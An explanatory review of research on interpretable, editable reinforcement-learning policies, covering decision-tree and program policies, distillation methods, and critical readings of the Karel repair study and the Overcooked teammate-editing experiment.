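# User studies of editing and debugging interpretable reinforcement-learning policies

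## What is an editable policy, and what can a person change in it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Many policies today are neural networks, and nobody can correct a large neural network by reading it. An editable policy takes a form that people can read and change by hand, usually a decision tree or a short piece of code. Researchers have built such policies for video games, simulated robots and simulated driving. One of their arguments for these policies is that someone who spots a mistake could fix it.

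At each step the agent observes a state, a list of numbers describing its situation. In cart pole, a common test problem where a cart has to balance a pole, the four numbers are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then takes an action, such as pushing the cart left or right, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to express what the agent should achieve. The return is the total reward over an episode. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The designer's wishes affect training only through the reward and the training environment, so if both leave out something the designer wants, training does not favour policies that provide it.

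Full-size network policies for continuous control have about 67,000 to 83,000 parameters, according to *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023). If a robot with such a policy turns left where it should stop, no single parameter holds that instruction, and changing a few parameters to correct the action in that state will probably change the action in others. A high score can also hide a fault. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can win by tracking the paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) points out that an importance map shows which inputs mattered to a decision but not how the network used them.

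Someone who dislikes what a network does can retrain it by running the learning algorithm again, from scratch or from the current policy. They can also make a reward change, which means altering the reward function and then retraining. A readable policy also allows a direct edit, in which a person changes the tree or code by hand with no further training.

### Trees and programs

A tree policy puts a test on some named feature of the state at each branching point and an action at each leaf. Take an invented delivery robot. Its whole policy might be a tree with two tests and three leaves:

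```
if obstacle_distance < 0.5:        stop
else if battery < 10:              drive to charger
else:                              drive to nearest customer
```

When an obstacle is 3 metres ahead and the battery is at 12%, the answer to both tests is no, so the robot drives to a customer.

How easily a person can follow a decision tree depends heavily on its size. According to *SPOT* (2025), a person can follow a tree by hand if its depth or number of leaves is bounded. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) recall in *Conservative Q-Improvement* that chess experts had trouble understanding an early chess program that explained itself in full, because the explanation was a huge decision tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) repeat the caution, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, that a deep tree may even be harder to read than a compact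 neural network.

A program policy is code with conditions and sometimes loops. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, defined a small language for such policies. A person writes a "sketch", a template that limits which programs are allowed, and a search then looks for the allowed program that best imitates a trained network. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-then-else choices between standard feedback controllers and left the conditions and constants open. The resulting program for the accelerator uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, in the sensor's units, and 0.40 otherwise. Every other constant is the same in both branches, so these two target speeds are an obvious place to start for a person who wants a slower car.

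Much of the later work uses Karel, a language for steering a robot around a grid. Programmers also used Karel in an experiment on repairing flawed policies by hand. The version in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) has five actions and five yes/no perceptions, and the paper's sample programs average about 18 symbols. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), a search starts from programs proposed by a language model, tries small variations, and moves to any variation with a higher return.

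### Distilling a network into a tree

The older way to get a tree policy is distillation, which trains a neural network first and then fits a readable policy to imitate it. The simplest version lets the network drive the robot, records the network's action in each state, and fits a tree to the recordings. This tends to fail because the tree's small mistakes carry the robot into states the network never visited, which the recordings don't cover. The usual remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It lets the tree drive, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these pairs to the data, fits a new tree to everything collected so far, and then repeats. In the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, DAgger worked better than fitting to the network's own states alone, both on simple control problems and on simulated robots.

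*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that gives more weight to states where a wrong action can reduce the return more. It weights each state s by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's expected return from that state and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a. For the delivery robot, the weight is large just in front of a pedestrian and close to zero on an empty pavement, so the fitting prioritizes getting the action right near the pedestrian. Many later methods borrow this weighting.

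VIPER's trees played a simplified Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes. They were meant for automatic verification, which a computer can manage at that size, but a person would find a tree that large hard to edit. INTERPRETER (Kohler and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of leaves, allows tests that compare two features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's, and writes the result as Python if-else statements. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) still find that extracted trees are often too complex to understand, and they prune them by trying one simplification at a time and re-running the policy to measure the return.

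### Training the tree directly

The other route skips the imitation. An ordinary test jumps from no to yes at its threshold, which gives gradient descent (the standard way of training networks, by many small adjustments) no slope to follow. A differentiable decision tree replaces the jump with a soft test:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of state features, w holds one weight per feature, b is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The result y lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability of a yes. A tree with one test and two leaves outputs y·L₁ + (1 − y)·L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the action probabilities at the leaves. This expression is smooth, so training can adjust all its parameters at once. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) brought this kind of tree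 to reinforcement learning.

A soft tree is not yet readable. Each test mixes every feature, and each decision blends every leaf. Conversion to an ordinary tree takes three steps:

1. In each test, keep only the feature k whose weight is largest in absolute size, and drop the rest.
2. Let α go to infinity, so that y becomes exactly 0 or 1. The test is now x_k > b/w_k, with the inequality reversed if w_k is negative.
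3. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

The 2023 paper by Paleja and colleagues gives a small numerical example. Let w = (2, 1), b = 1 and α = 1. For the state x = (2, 3), the full soft test computes 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, so y is about 0.998. Conversion drops the second feature, which reduces the sum to 4 − 1 = 3 and y to about 0.95. The resulting hard test, x₁ > 0.5, also gives yes for this state. For the state (0, 3), however, the soft test computes 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, so y is about 0.88, a fairly confident yes, while the hard test gives no because 0 is less than 0.5. The tests disagree because the soft test's yes depended on the second feature, which conversion removed.

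The effect of converting a differentiable tree to hard, single-feature tests varies widely from task to task. The best differentiable tree of Silva and colleagues scored 500 on cart pole before conversion and 499.5 after. On lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the score fell from 97.9 to −88. In 2023 experiments by Paleja and colleagues, converting a pole-balancing tree after training reduced its return from 1,000 to 5. Their method avoids this problem by converting the tree at every step of training, so the agent always acts on hard tests and the tests are soft only in the gradient calculation. Trees trained this way, with a constant action at each leaf, reached a return of 984 on the same task.

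Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, likewise train hard trees from the start, with about 50 nodes on average. They report losses from both distillation and late conversion, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives detailed figures showing large losses on several tasks. This matters for editing because a person works only on the converted tree, and some of its faults may come from the conversion and could have been prevented by a better training method.

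### Three edits to the delivery robot

Suppose the robot with the three-leaf policy earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers, and loses 20 for a flat battery and 50 for a collision.

An owner might edit the policy to fix a bug. Returning to the charger from the far side of the district takes 18% of the battery, but the robot sets off at 12% and runs out of power in the street. The direct edit changes one number, from `battery < 10` to `battery < 20`. Retraining could also find a better threshold, but only if the simulator includes the distant addresses. If it left them out the first time, retraining under the same conditions will most likely reproduce the fault. The owner could instead change the reward, raising the penalty for a flat battery to, say, 100, and train again. That pushes the threshold up but doesn't set its value, so the robot may spend its afternoons on the charger. Still,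 training weighs charging time against deliveries, whereas the owner's 20% is a guess.

The shop changes its goal and now wants the robot to serve whoever has waited longest. The direct edit replaces the action at the third leaf, `drive to nearest customer`, with `drive to longest-waiting customer`. Retraining on the old reward would not help, because it gives the same 10 points for any parcel. A person could change the reward to subtract points for every minute a customer waits, but would have to decide how many. The edited robot will probably deliver fewer parcels per hour and so score lower on the old reward, even though it does what the shop asked.

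**An added constraint.** The town bans robots from School Street between eight and nine in the morning. In a program, this is one new line at the top:

```
if next_street == "School Street" and hour == 8:   wait
else if obstacle_distance < 0.5:                   stop
else if battery < 20:                              drive to charger
else:                                              drive to longest-waiting customer
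```

The same rule is clumsier in a strict tree, where each test uses only one feature. It needs a test for the street and, below that, a test for the hour, and a "no" to either must lead to a copy of the original tree. The original tree therefore appears twice, and the number of leaves grows from three to seven. The rule's position also matters. At the top of the tree, it applies even when the battery is nearly empty, so the robot might stand at the corner until the battery runs out. If the rule is just above the delivery leaf, it would let a robot on its way to the charger drive past the school.

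Retraining under the old reward won't keep the robot off School Street unless the engineers also close the street in the simulator. They could instead add a penalty for entering to the reward, but they would have to choose its size carefully. If staying out means losing one delivery, worth 10 points, then with a penalty of 5 the robot still scores higher by entering. With a penalty of 50 it scores higher by staying out, but the trained policy still isn't guaranteed to obey the rule in every state. The line of code does guarantee this, provided the robot's map and clock are right.

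Roth and colleagues made the general argument for direct edits in 2019, using the example of a household robot whose owner goes on a diet. The owner could open the robot's settings and change the relevant part of the policy, which "would be faster than the agent having to learn the simple change over time". They offered this claim as motivation and didn't test it, though it is plausible. The delivery robot makes the claim look obvious, but an invented tree with three leaves is a favorable case for editing because its features have sensible names, its owner already knows what is wrong, and nothing else in the tree depends on the number that changes.

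Edits are also limited to the features and actions that the policy already has. If no sensor detects which street comes next, no one can write the School Street rule. Kohler and colleagues give an example from the submarine game Seaquest, where a policy cannot take account of the oxygen supply if the state description omits the oxygen bar. They changed programs with very small edits that stayed within this limit, such as replacing the opponent's position with the ball's in Pong. These are author edits, which researchers make themselves to show that a correction is possible. Participant edits, made by people recruited for a study, are much better evidence of what other people can do.

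### Predicting, finding the fault, repairing it

Papers on readable policies often fail to distinguish three abilities, though a person can have one without the others. The first is predicting what a policy will do in a given state. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network for cart pole, and asked which action each would choose in five states. People finished faster with the tree and the list, and rated them as easier to interpret and use. In the 2023 study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 people calculated the outputs of driving policies, and were quicker and more accurate with a tree than with a network. Both studies are reasonable tests of whether people can trace a policy, but neither asked anyone to find a mistake in one or change it.

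Finding a fault takes more than tracing a decision. Anyone can work out that the delivery robot at 12% battery drives on to the next customer, but to see that this is wrong, a person has to think to check that state and know that the trip back takes 18%. Kohler and colleagues (2025) distinguish between working out a single action and reading through the whole policy. Finding faults seems to depend on reading the whole policy. A tree can be easy to use for a single action but hard to read in full, because each decision follows only one path through it.

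Repair is different again, because the person has to choose a change and predict its effect on every state that passes through the altered part. The right edit can be unclear even when the fault is obvious. Bastani and colleagues ran a verification tool on their tree for a toy version of Pong and found a starting position from which the tree lost. They responded by making the paddle slightly longer and left the policy unchanged.

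A study of editing has to test whether people can find or repair faults in a policy, and good results on prediction don't show that they can do either. There is some direct evidence that reading a policy without being able to change it helps little. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the cooking game Overcooked in which people who could look at their AI teammate's tree but not change it scored no better than people who never saw it.

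## Can programmers repair a flawed policy program by hand?

In 2021 Dweep Trivedi, Jesse Zhang and two colleagues at the University of Southern California gave three programmers some policy programs that only partly worked and asked them to raise the scores. The experiment is a small part of *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, which is mainly about LEAPS, a method for generating such programs automatically. The average score rose on all three tasks, and by a lot on two of them. But the participants weren't always repairing the programs in the usual sense, since in one published example someone wrote a new program and switched the old one off.

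### The robot and its programs

The programs steer the Karel robot around a walled grid where some cells hold markers. Richard Pattis designed Karel's language to teach programming to beginners. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. It can sense whether the way is clear in front and on either side, and whether it is standing on a marker. Programs combine these perceptions with IF, IFELSE and WHILE, and a REPEAT command runs a block up to 19 times. The language has no variables or subroutines, as Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis note in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024). A program therefore can't store how many markers the robot has placed, because only the position in the program carries over from one step to the next.

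Each of the three tasks has a top score of 1. In TopOff, the robot must add a second marker to each cell in the bottom row that already holds one. In FourCorner, it must place one marker in every corner. In Harvester, it must collect 36 markers from a 6-by-6 grid.

LEAPS receives only the return, with no description of these goals. It first trains a neural network on tens of thousands of random Karel programs. One half of the network compresses a program into a list of 256 numbers, and the other half turns the list back into a program. Training also pushes programs that behave alike towards similar lists. LEAPS then samples a batch of lists, decodes each one into a program, runs the programs on the task, and averages the lists that scored best. It samples the next batch near that average and repeats the process for up to 1,000 rounds.

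The LEAPS search can fail. Trivedi and colleagues plotted one FourCorner search that ran for all 1,000 rounds without settling, and they suspect that it started too far from a good program. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, identify a more general weakness. LEAPS judges each candidate by its total return, so the search gets no information about which parts of a program were right or wrong. A person watching the robot can often see this quickly, so there is good reason to expect hand repair to work here.

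Trivedi and colleagues ran LEAPS five times per task with different random seeds and gave participants the program with the median score. This was a fair way to choose because it ruled out picking an unusually easy program to fix. The study covered only three of the paper's six tasks. LEAPS had already solved two of the others, which left nothing to repair. The study also omitted CleanHouse, where the robot has to clear markers from a set of rooms and the LEAPS program did little more than wander and pick up some of them. The three programs' scores still ranged from 0.86 on TopOff to 0.25 on FourCorner.

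### The repair sessions

The paper calls its participants "non-expert humans", but they all had programming experience. They were new to Karel's language and to the tasks. The acknowledgments thank three participants, who may well have been people the researchers knew.

Each participant had 90 minutes, 30 per program, to learn the language, work out what the programs did, and test changes. They first tried to improve each program with at most five edits, then tried again with at most three. They could ask the researchers clarifying questions but got no advice on how to improve a program. The reward stayed the same throughout, so the study tested whether people could fix faults, not whether they could change a goal or add a constraint.

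The screen showed videos of the robot running the current program, next to a box where the participant could edit the code. Other boxes showed the rewards for the new version, the original program and the participant's best attempt so far. An error message appeared if the code was invalid or contained too many edits.

Trivedi and colleagues counted edits by Levenshtein distance, here the smallest number of statements that must be added, removed or substituted to turn one program into another. Adding, removing or changing one action, such as `move`, or one IF, WHILE, IFELSE, ELSE or REPEAT counted as one edit. Putting 30 existing lines inside a loop counts as one edit because it adds a single REPEAT, while moving one line counts as two, a removal and an addition. Changes that a participant tried and then discarded did not count, because the measure compares only the original program with the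 edited version.

These are the mean scores of the three participants, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the average score of a neural network that the researchers trained on the same task.

| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.32 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.92 (0.12) | 0.29 |
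| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.90 |

With only three people, the mean and standard deviation can determine some of the individual scores. If every correct corner in FourCorner is worth 0.25, the only three scores with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35 are 1, 1 and 0.25. That means two people solved the task completely with three edits, and the third made no progress. With five edits, the scores must have been 1, 1 and 0.75.

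The TopOff figures for three edits are also consistent with two perfect scores and one program still at its original 0.86, although similar combinations are possible. In Harvester, the three-edit program printed in the paper scores 0.77, so the other two participants must have averaged about 0.89. With five edits, all three participants scored 0.89, or about 32 of the 36 markers.

Typically, two out of three people fixed the program within the tighter limit or matched the best result anyone achieved. That is encouraging for half an hour's work in an unfamiliar language. The average doesn't show that at least one person made no progress with three edits on at least one task.

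### What the participants changed

The original FourCorner program is mostly useless turning. Written out in a slightly tidied form, it looks like this:

```
turnRight
turnRight
move
turnRight          (about 30 times)
putMarker
turnRight
turnRight
```

The robot takes one step, spins on the spot, and puts down a single marker. The marker happens to be in a corner, which earns 0.25. One participant's three-edit version scores 1:

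```
turnRight
turnRight
move
turnRight          (about 30 times)
REPEAT 4 times:
    REPEAT 9 times:
        move
    putMarker
    turnRight
turnRight
```

This version adds two loops and a `move` that were missing before. After the spinning, the robot faces along a wall. It moves nine steps to the next corner of a grid ten cells wide, puts down a marker and turns right. It does this four times, marking all four corners and ending where it started. The participant didn't need to work out which way the robot faces after some 30 right turns, because the animation showed it. They also didn't need to clean up the spinning, which wastes time but doesn't reduce the reward.

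The edit's `REPEAT 9` fits only a grid exactly ten cells wide, a weakness that doesn't show up in the score. On a larger grid the robot would stop partway along the wall, and at least three of its four markers would end up in the wrong place. A loop that continues while the front is clear would have taken the same single edit and worked on a grid of any size. The best FourCorner program that LEAPS found uses such a loop. When Trivedi and colleagues moved the LEAPS programs to a 100-by-100 grid without further training, the average FourCorner score stayed at 0.45. The edited program would have failed this test. It's a pity that they report no such test for the participants' programs, because generalizing to larger grids is one of the paper's main arguments for program policies.

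The five-edit TopOff program is stranger. The original repeats one routine four times: turn and step until there is a marker underfoot, add a marker, and step on. A participant brought it to a perfect score as follows:

```
WHILE frontIsClear:
    IF markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
WHILE frontIsClear:
    (the whole original program)
```

The first loop moves the robot along the row, adding a marker wherever there is one already, and stops when the robot reaches the wall. The front is then no longer clear, so the second loop never starts and none of the original code runs. The first loop's four statements match a model solution that the researchers had written. The participant used four edits to write a new program and the fifth to disable the old one.

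This doesn't show that the person could repair the LEAPS program, or even that they understood it, although it was a clever use of the rules and might be the right decision in ordinary software work. The score would have been the same if the original had been valid but meaningless code. The same is partly true of FourCorner, where five statements produce nearly all of the edited program's behavior and only two of them were in the original.

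The three-edit TopOff program also scores 1, and it keeps more of the original routine. It puts the first search for a marker inside a loop that runs nine times, and lets the robot step forward only when the front is clear. If the row has fewer than nine markers, the robot eventually reaches the last cell, which never has one, and the program keeps checking for a marker there forever. The simulator has to stop the program, and the task doesn't penalize this, though it would probably be considered a bug on a real robot.

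Harvester comes closest to repair as most programmers would understand it. The original program is a long list of pick-ups, steps and left turns with no loops. One five-edit version drops the two opening turns and puts two stretches of the path into loops that run three times each, so the robot covers far more of the grid with almost the same instructions. The participant had to notice that the program was tracing the sides of a path and stopping too early on the long sides. The researchers' own solution has 13 statements, too many to insert with five edits, so participants here had little choice but to work with the existing code.

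### From 97% to 61%

The paper's summary figures are an average improvement of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. The authors' project page for *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* repeats both numbers without the number of participants. They are averages of the percentage gains on the three tasks:

- three edits: (10.5 + 200 + 80.9) / 3 = 97.1
- five edits: (16.3 + 268 + 89.4) / 3 = 124.6

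Most of the average improvement comes from FourCorner. Its original program scored 0.25, so each additional corner counts as a 100% improvement. In TopOff, the original program scored 0.86, so even a perfect program can't gain more than 16%. Without FourCorner, the average improvements drop to about 46% and 53%.

Averaging the returns before calculating the percentage gain makes the result less sensitive to low starting scores. The mean return of the three original programs was 0.53. It rose to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, gains of about 61% and 78%. Participants removed about two thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score with three edits, and almost nine tenths with five. The larger percentages are arithmetically correct, but a reader could easily take them to mean that editing typically doubles a program's score, which happened only in FourCorner.

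### What the experiment didn't compare

Everyone made the five-edit attempt first, so by the time they started the three-edit version, they had already studied the program, watched it run and perhaps found a solution. Of the two published FourCorner edits, the five-edit version places a marker in the first corner and then repeats the walk three times. The three-edit version repeats the walk four times and so needs no separate first marker. It looks like a more compact version of the same idea, whether or not the same person wrote both. The three-edit scores therefore show how small a successful change can be, but people who had only ever had three edits could score quite a bit lower.

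The live reward display also let participants work by trial and error. They could make a change, see whether the reward rose, and repeat until time ran out, while the interface kept track of the best result. Trivedi and colleagues don't report how many versions each person tried. Someone who understood the program and fixed it on the first attempt would get the same score as someone who found the fix by chance on the twentieth. Outside a simulator, an owner editing a delivery robot's program would rarely get twenty attempts without consequences.

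Trial and error can work well in Karel even without any understanding. Carvalho and colleagues tested a simple hill-climbing algorithm on the same tasks, which starts with a random program and replaces randomly chosen pieces with random new ones for as long as that raises the return. It matched or outperformed LEAPS on every task. A useful control, which nobody seems to have run, would start the hill climber from the three programs that the participants received, with the same limits on edits. If it also scored 0.9, the human results would be weak evidence about readability.

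The study also had no group that wrote programs from scratch, which is probably its most serious gap given the TopOff edit. The model solution for TopOff has four statements and the one for FourCorner has seven, so a programmer with half an hour and a working simulator could plausibly write either. If people writing from scratch did just as well, the LEAPS programs did not help the participants who edited them, and may even have hindered them.

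Another alternative was to run more LEAPS searches. The median FourCorner program scored 0.25, but the best of the five searches had already produced one that puts a marker in every corner, and the researchers could have used it without any editing. Each search took between four and ten minutes, so several more would have fitted into one participant's half-hour. More searching of the same kind might not have helped much with Harvester, where the best program LEAPS found was still a list of moves with no loops.

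The edited programs scored far higher than the main neural network on TopOff and FourCorner, where it scored 0.32 and 0.29, but only about the same on Harvester. On the first two tasks, they also beat a second network that received Karel's yes/no perceptions instead of the full grid and scored 0.63 and 0.36. Decision trees that the researchers distilled with VIPER scored 0.30 and 0.40. On Harvester, the main network scored 0.90 without human help, while the participants raised the LEAPS program's score from 0.47 to 0.89. Half an hour of editing there made up for the weakness of the program search, but the only gain over the network was a readable result. The participants also had an advantage over the network, because they could watch the robot and knew the task, so they didn't have to discover the goal from rewards.

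### Has anyone repeated it?

Later researchers have reused the Karel tasks heavily, but apparently not to test whether programmers can repair policies by hand. They compare automatic methods by return. Liu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on LEAPS, built a system that chains several short programs together and beat LEAPS by large margins on the original tasks. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) and *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* both reran LEAPS as a baseline, the former with 216 searches of up to 1,000 iterations each. *InnateCoder* (2025), which uses a language model to supply useful pieces of program, had the highest average return on every Karel task in a comparison with LEAPS's search, hill climbing and the system of Liu and colleagues. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026)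 reused the tasks and the dataset of 50,000 programs, and measured return and the number of different programs its method explored.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the original experiment in one sentence as a user study in which people successfully analysed and modified a program to get a better reward. The scores support that description, but "analysed" overstates what a participant did who bypassed the original program entirely. Better search methods also make the 2021 experiment less relevant in one respect, because they may not produce the faults that people repaired in it. A new study would need programs with faults that current methods still produce.

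The closest study to a follow-up is *Can You Improve My Code?* (2023), in which people wrote the programs and an automatic local search improved them. The researchers recruited computing science students through university mailing lists and gave them an hour to write a program for a lunar-landing game or a highway-driving game, in an editor that let them run their code and watch the result. Higher scores earned higher payment. The study did not test whether people can fix a program that a machine has written, but much of its set-up would suit a larger repair study. The researchers also stored every version that participants evaluated. Similar records from the Karel sessions could show whether people found the fault before they changed anything, or just kept trying changes until the reward went up.

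## Do people get better results from an AI teammate when they can edit its decision tree?

People who could edit an AI teammate's decision tree got better results in one of two kitchens in a 2024 Overcooked experiment. Paleja and colleagues had 50 people play the cooperative cooking game with an AI teammate, and ten of them could edit its tree between rounds. In one kitchen, these ten reached higher best scores than people who had the same tree but couldn't edit it. In the other, editing brought no measurable gain and may have done some harm. A neural network that participants couldn't read or change outscored most of the tree groups in both kitchens.

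The design is stronger than that of the Karel study because it allows a comparison with 40 people who couldn't edit their teammates, which either stayed fixed or retrained themselves. Its weakness is that the trees were so small, and one of them played so badly, that it's hard to tell whether people were repairing a policy or replacing it.

### Two kitchens

In Overcooked-AI, a simplified research version of a commercial video game, two cooks share a kitchen. They fetch ingredients, put them in pots, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same points for each soup. A round lasts 200 time steps. Paleja and colleagues made both cooks move at the same time, because an AI that acts faster than a person could otherwise make up for bad teamwork with speed.

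They wanted editable teammates because the existing ones were rigid. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can work efficiently by passing ingredients across the middle counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available AI teammate, the AI froze for about 80% of the rest of the round and the team scored 0. The team could score 40 points if the person gave up on handoffs and each cook carried ingredients around the ring separately, as the AI did. This is a single hand-picked example, but it makes a good case for editing because the person knew exactly what the AI should do and couldn't tell it.

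The experiment itself used two other kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks and they must pass onions and plates across it, so neither can make soup alone. Each soup is worth 60 points. Optional Collaboration is larger, has tomatoes as well as onions, and lets each cook work alone. A soup with one ingredient is worth 30 points there and a mixed soup 50, but passing ingredients across the central counter takes extra time. In both kitchens, the cooks also earn 3 to 5 points for useful steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot.

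For Optional Collaboration, the researchers also wrote two fixed strategies by hand and had a pair of scripted cooks play them. The cooks scored 306 when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients to make mixed soups.

### From 256 leaves to two

The AI receives 13 yes/no features describing what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and what is on the counters. Each of its actions is a complete task, such as getting an onion or placing an ingredient on the counter. A separate path-finding program works out the individual steps and recalculates the route at every time step, so the tree doesn't need to specify movement. This makes the tree much easier to edit, because someone can swap one task for another without knowing about coordinates or directions.

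Paleja and colleagues trained a differentiable decision tree that uses hard, single-feature tests throughout training. Each leaf holds action probabilities instead of one fixed action, so a leaf might send the cook for an onion 80% of the time and for a dish 20%. Trees with a single action per leaf would have been easier to read, but they didn't reach similar scores in training. The tree learned alongside a second agent that stood in for the human player, and training took about 12 hours on a desktop computer.

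Small trees also trained badly. The researchers tried trees with 8 to 256 leaves in Forced Coordination, and the larger ones scored higher. Few people would want to edit a tree with 256 leaves, so the researchers trained a large tree and then deleted the parts the agent could never reach, a method they call contextual pruning.

The pruning algorithm works down from the top of the tree and tracks the values each feature can still have. At the top, every feature can lie between 0 and 1, and each test narrows the range for the branches below it. If the first test is `soup_ready > 0.4`, then `soup_ready` must lie between 0.4 and 1 on the "yes" side. A later test on that side for `soup_ready > 0.2` is always true, so the algorithm can remove the test and everything on its "no" side. It can also remove a test such as `soup_ready > 1.3`, which no state passes. Training adjusts thresholds freely,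 so a large tree can collect many tests of both kinds.

The pruned tree behaves exactly like the full one because the algorithm removes only parts the agent never uses, but the simplifications that Ringer and Tokic try can change what a policy does.

Pruning left two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration. A tree with two leaves has a single test. After 12 hours of training, the agent asked one yes/no question about the kitchen, ignored the other 12 features, and picked its next errand from one of two sets of probabilities. An invented tree of the same size might look like this:

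```
if soup_ready:    get soup 90%, get dish 10%
else:             get onion 70%, place onion on counter 30%
```

Anyone can understand this tree in a few seconds. There is also very little in it to repair.

The trees scored lower than the networks before anyone edited them. Over 50 simulated games alongside the partner it had trained with, the Forced Coordination tree averaged 315 points, about 22% below the 403 averaged by that kitchen's network. In Optional Collaboration, the tree averaged 171 points, about 42% below the network's 295 and little more than half the score of the scripted cooks who worked separately.

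### Five groups of ten

Each participant joined one of five groups at random and stayed in it for both kitchens. The groups differed in the AI teammate and in what happened after each round:

- **Editing.** People could add or remove tests, change the feature in a test, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. The tree could grow to a depth of four, which allows 16 leaves. There was no time limit.
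- **Automatic retraining.** The software fitted a model of the person to their recent play, then trained the tree for five minutes with this model as its partner. If the new tree did worse than the old one in simulated games with the model, the software went back to the old one. The person then saw the resulting tree.
- **Visible fixed tree.** People looked at the tree but couldn't change it.
- **Hidden fixed tree.** People had the same tree as a teammate but never saw it.
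- **Neural network.** People played with a fixed network and saw nothing of how it worked.

The network was trained with fictitious co-play, a method that pairs an AI with many simulated partners of different skill so that it can work with unfamiliar teammates. It trained with 96 partners per kitchen, while the tree trained with only one. The network group therefore differed from the tree groups in both the form of the policy and the variety of its training partners, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

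Everyone answered a questionnaire about their background, played a short tutorial, and then played four rounds in each kitchen, in random order. The researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the fourth round, so editors had three chances to change the tree before then. Sessions took 71 minutes on average. Participants were between 18 and 32, all had some college education, and most studied engineering.

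All four tree groups had the same teammate in the first round, so any differences between them in that round came from the participants or from chance.

### Scores in the two kitchens

Paleja and colleagues compared the groups on each person's best score over the four rounds and, separately, on scores in the final round. They plot the scores but give no group averages in the text, so the table shows which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups didn't really differ.

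| Comparison | Forced Coordination, best score | Forced Coordination, final round | Optional Collaboration, best score | Optional Collaboration, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network above editing | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 | not significant | not significant |
| Network above retraining | p < 0.01 | p = 0.0275, just short of significant | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |
| Network above visible tree | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |
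| Network above hidden tree | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |
| Editing above retraining | not significant | not significant | p < 0.05 | not significant |
| Editing above visible tree | not significant | not significant | p < 0.05 | significant, no p-value given |
| Editing above hidden tree | not significant | not significant | p < 0.05 | not significant |
| Visible tree above hidden tree | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |

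In Forced Coordination, the network beat every tree group on best score. These p-values come from Dunn's test, which ranks all 50 people by score and compares the groups' average ranks. Every group had ten people, so a smaller p-value means a larger gap in average rank. The editing group had the largest gap to the network, so it must have had the lowest average rank of the five groups. That could be chance, since the four tree groups didn't differ significantly from one another, but it counts somewhat against the idea that editing helps.

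Several editors nevertheless beat the network group's highest score in the third and fourth rounds. Together with the low average rank, this suggests that a few editors built excellent teammates while most of the others ended up with poor ones.

The editors' scores in this kitchen also fell after the first round and then rose again. Paleja and colleagues relate this to Bruce Tuckman's 1965 model of team development, in which new teams often get worse before they find a way of working together. The starting tree was a reasonable partner, so a simpler explanation may be that people's first changes broke it. The two explanations predict different edits, but the paper doesn't report how many changes people made, how large their trees became or how long they spent on them.

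Editing helped in Optional Collaboration, where the editing group beat the retraining group and both groups with fixed trees on best score. Paleja (2023), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis with an earlier account of the experiment, reports the same three results and adds that the p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons. The network group didn't differ significantly from the editing group, but ten people per group is far too few to show that the two were equally good.

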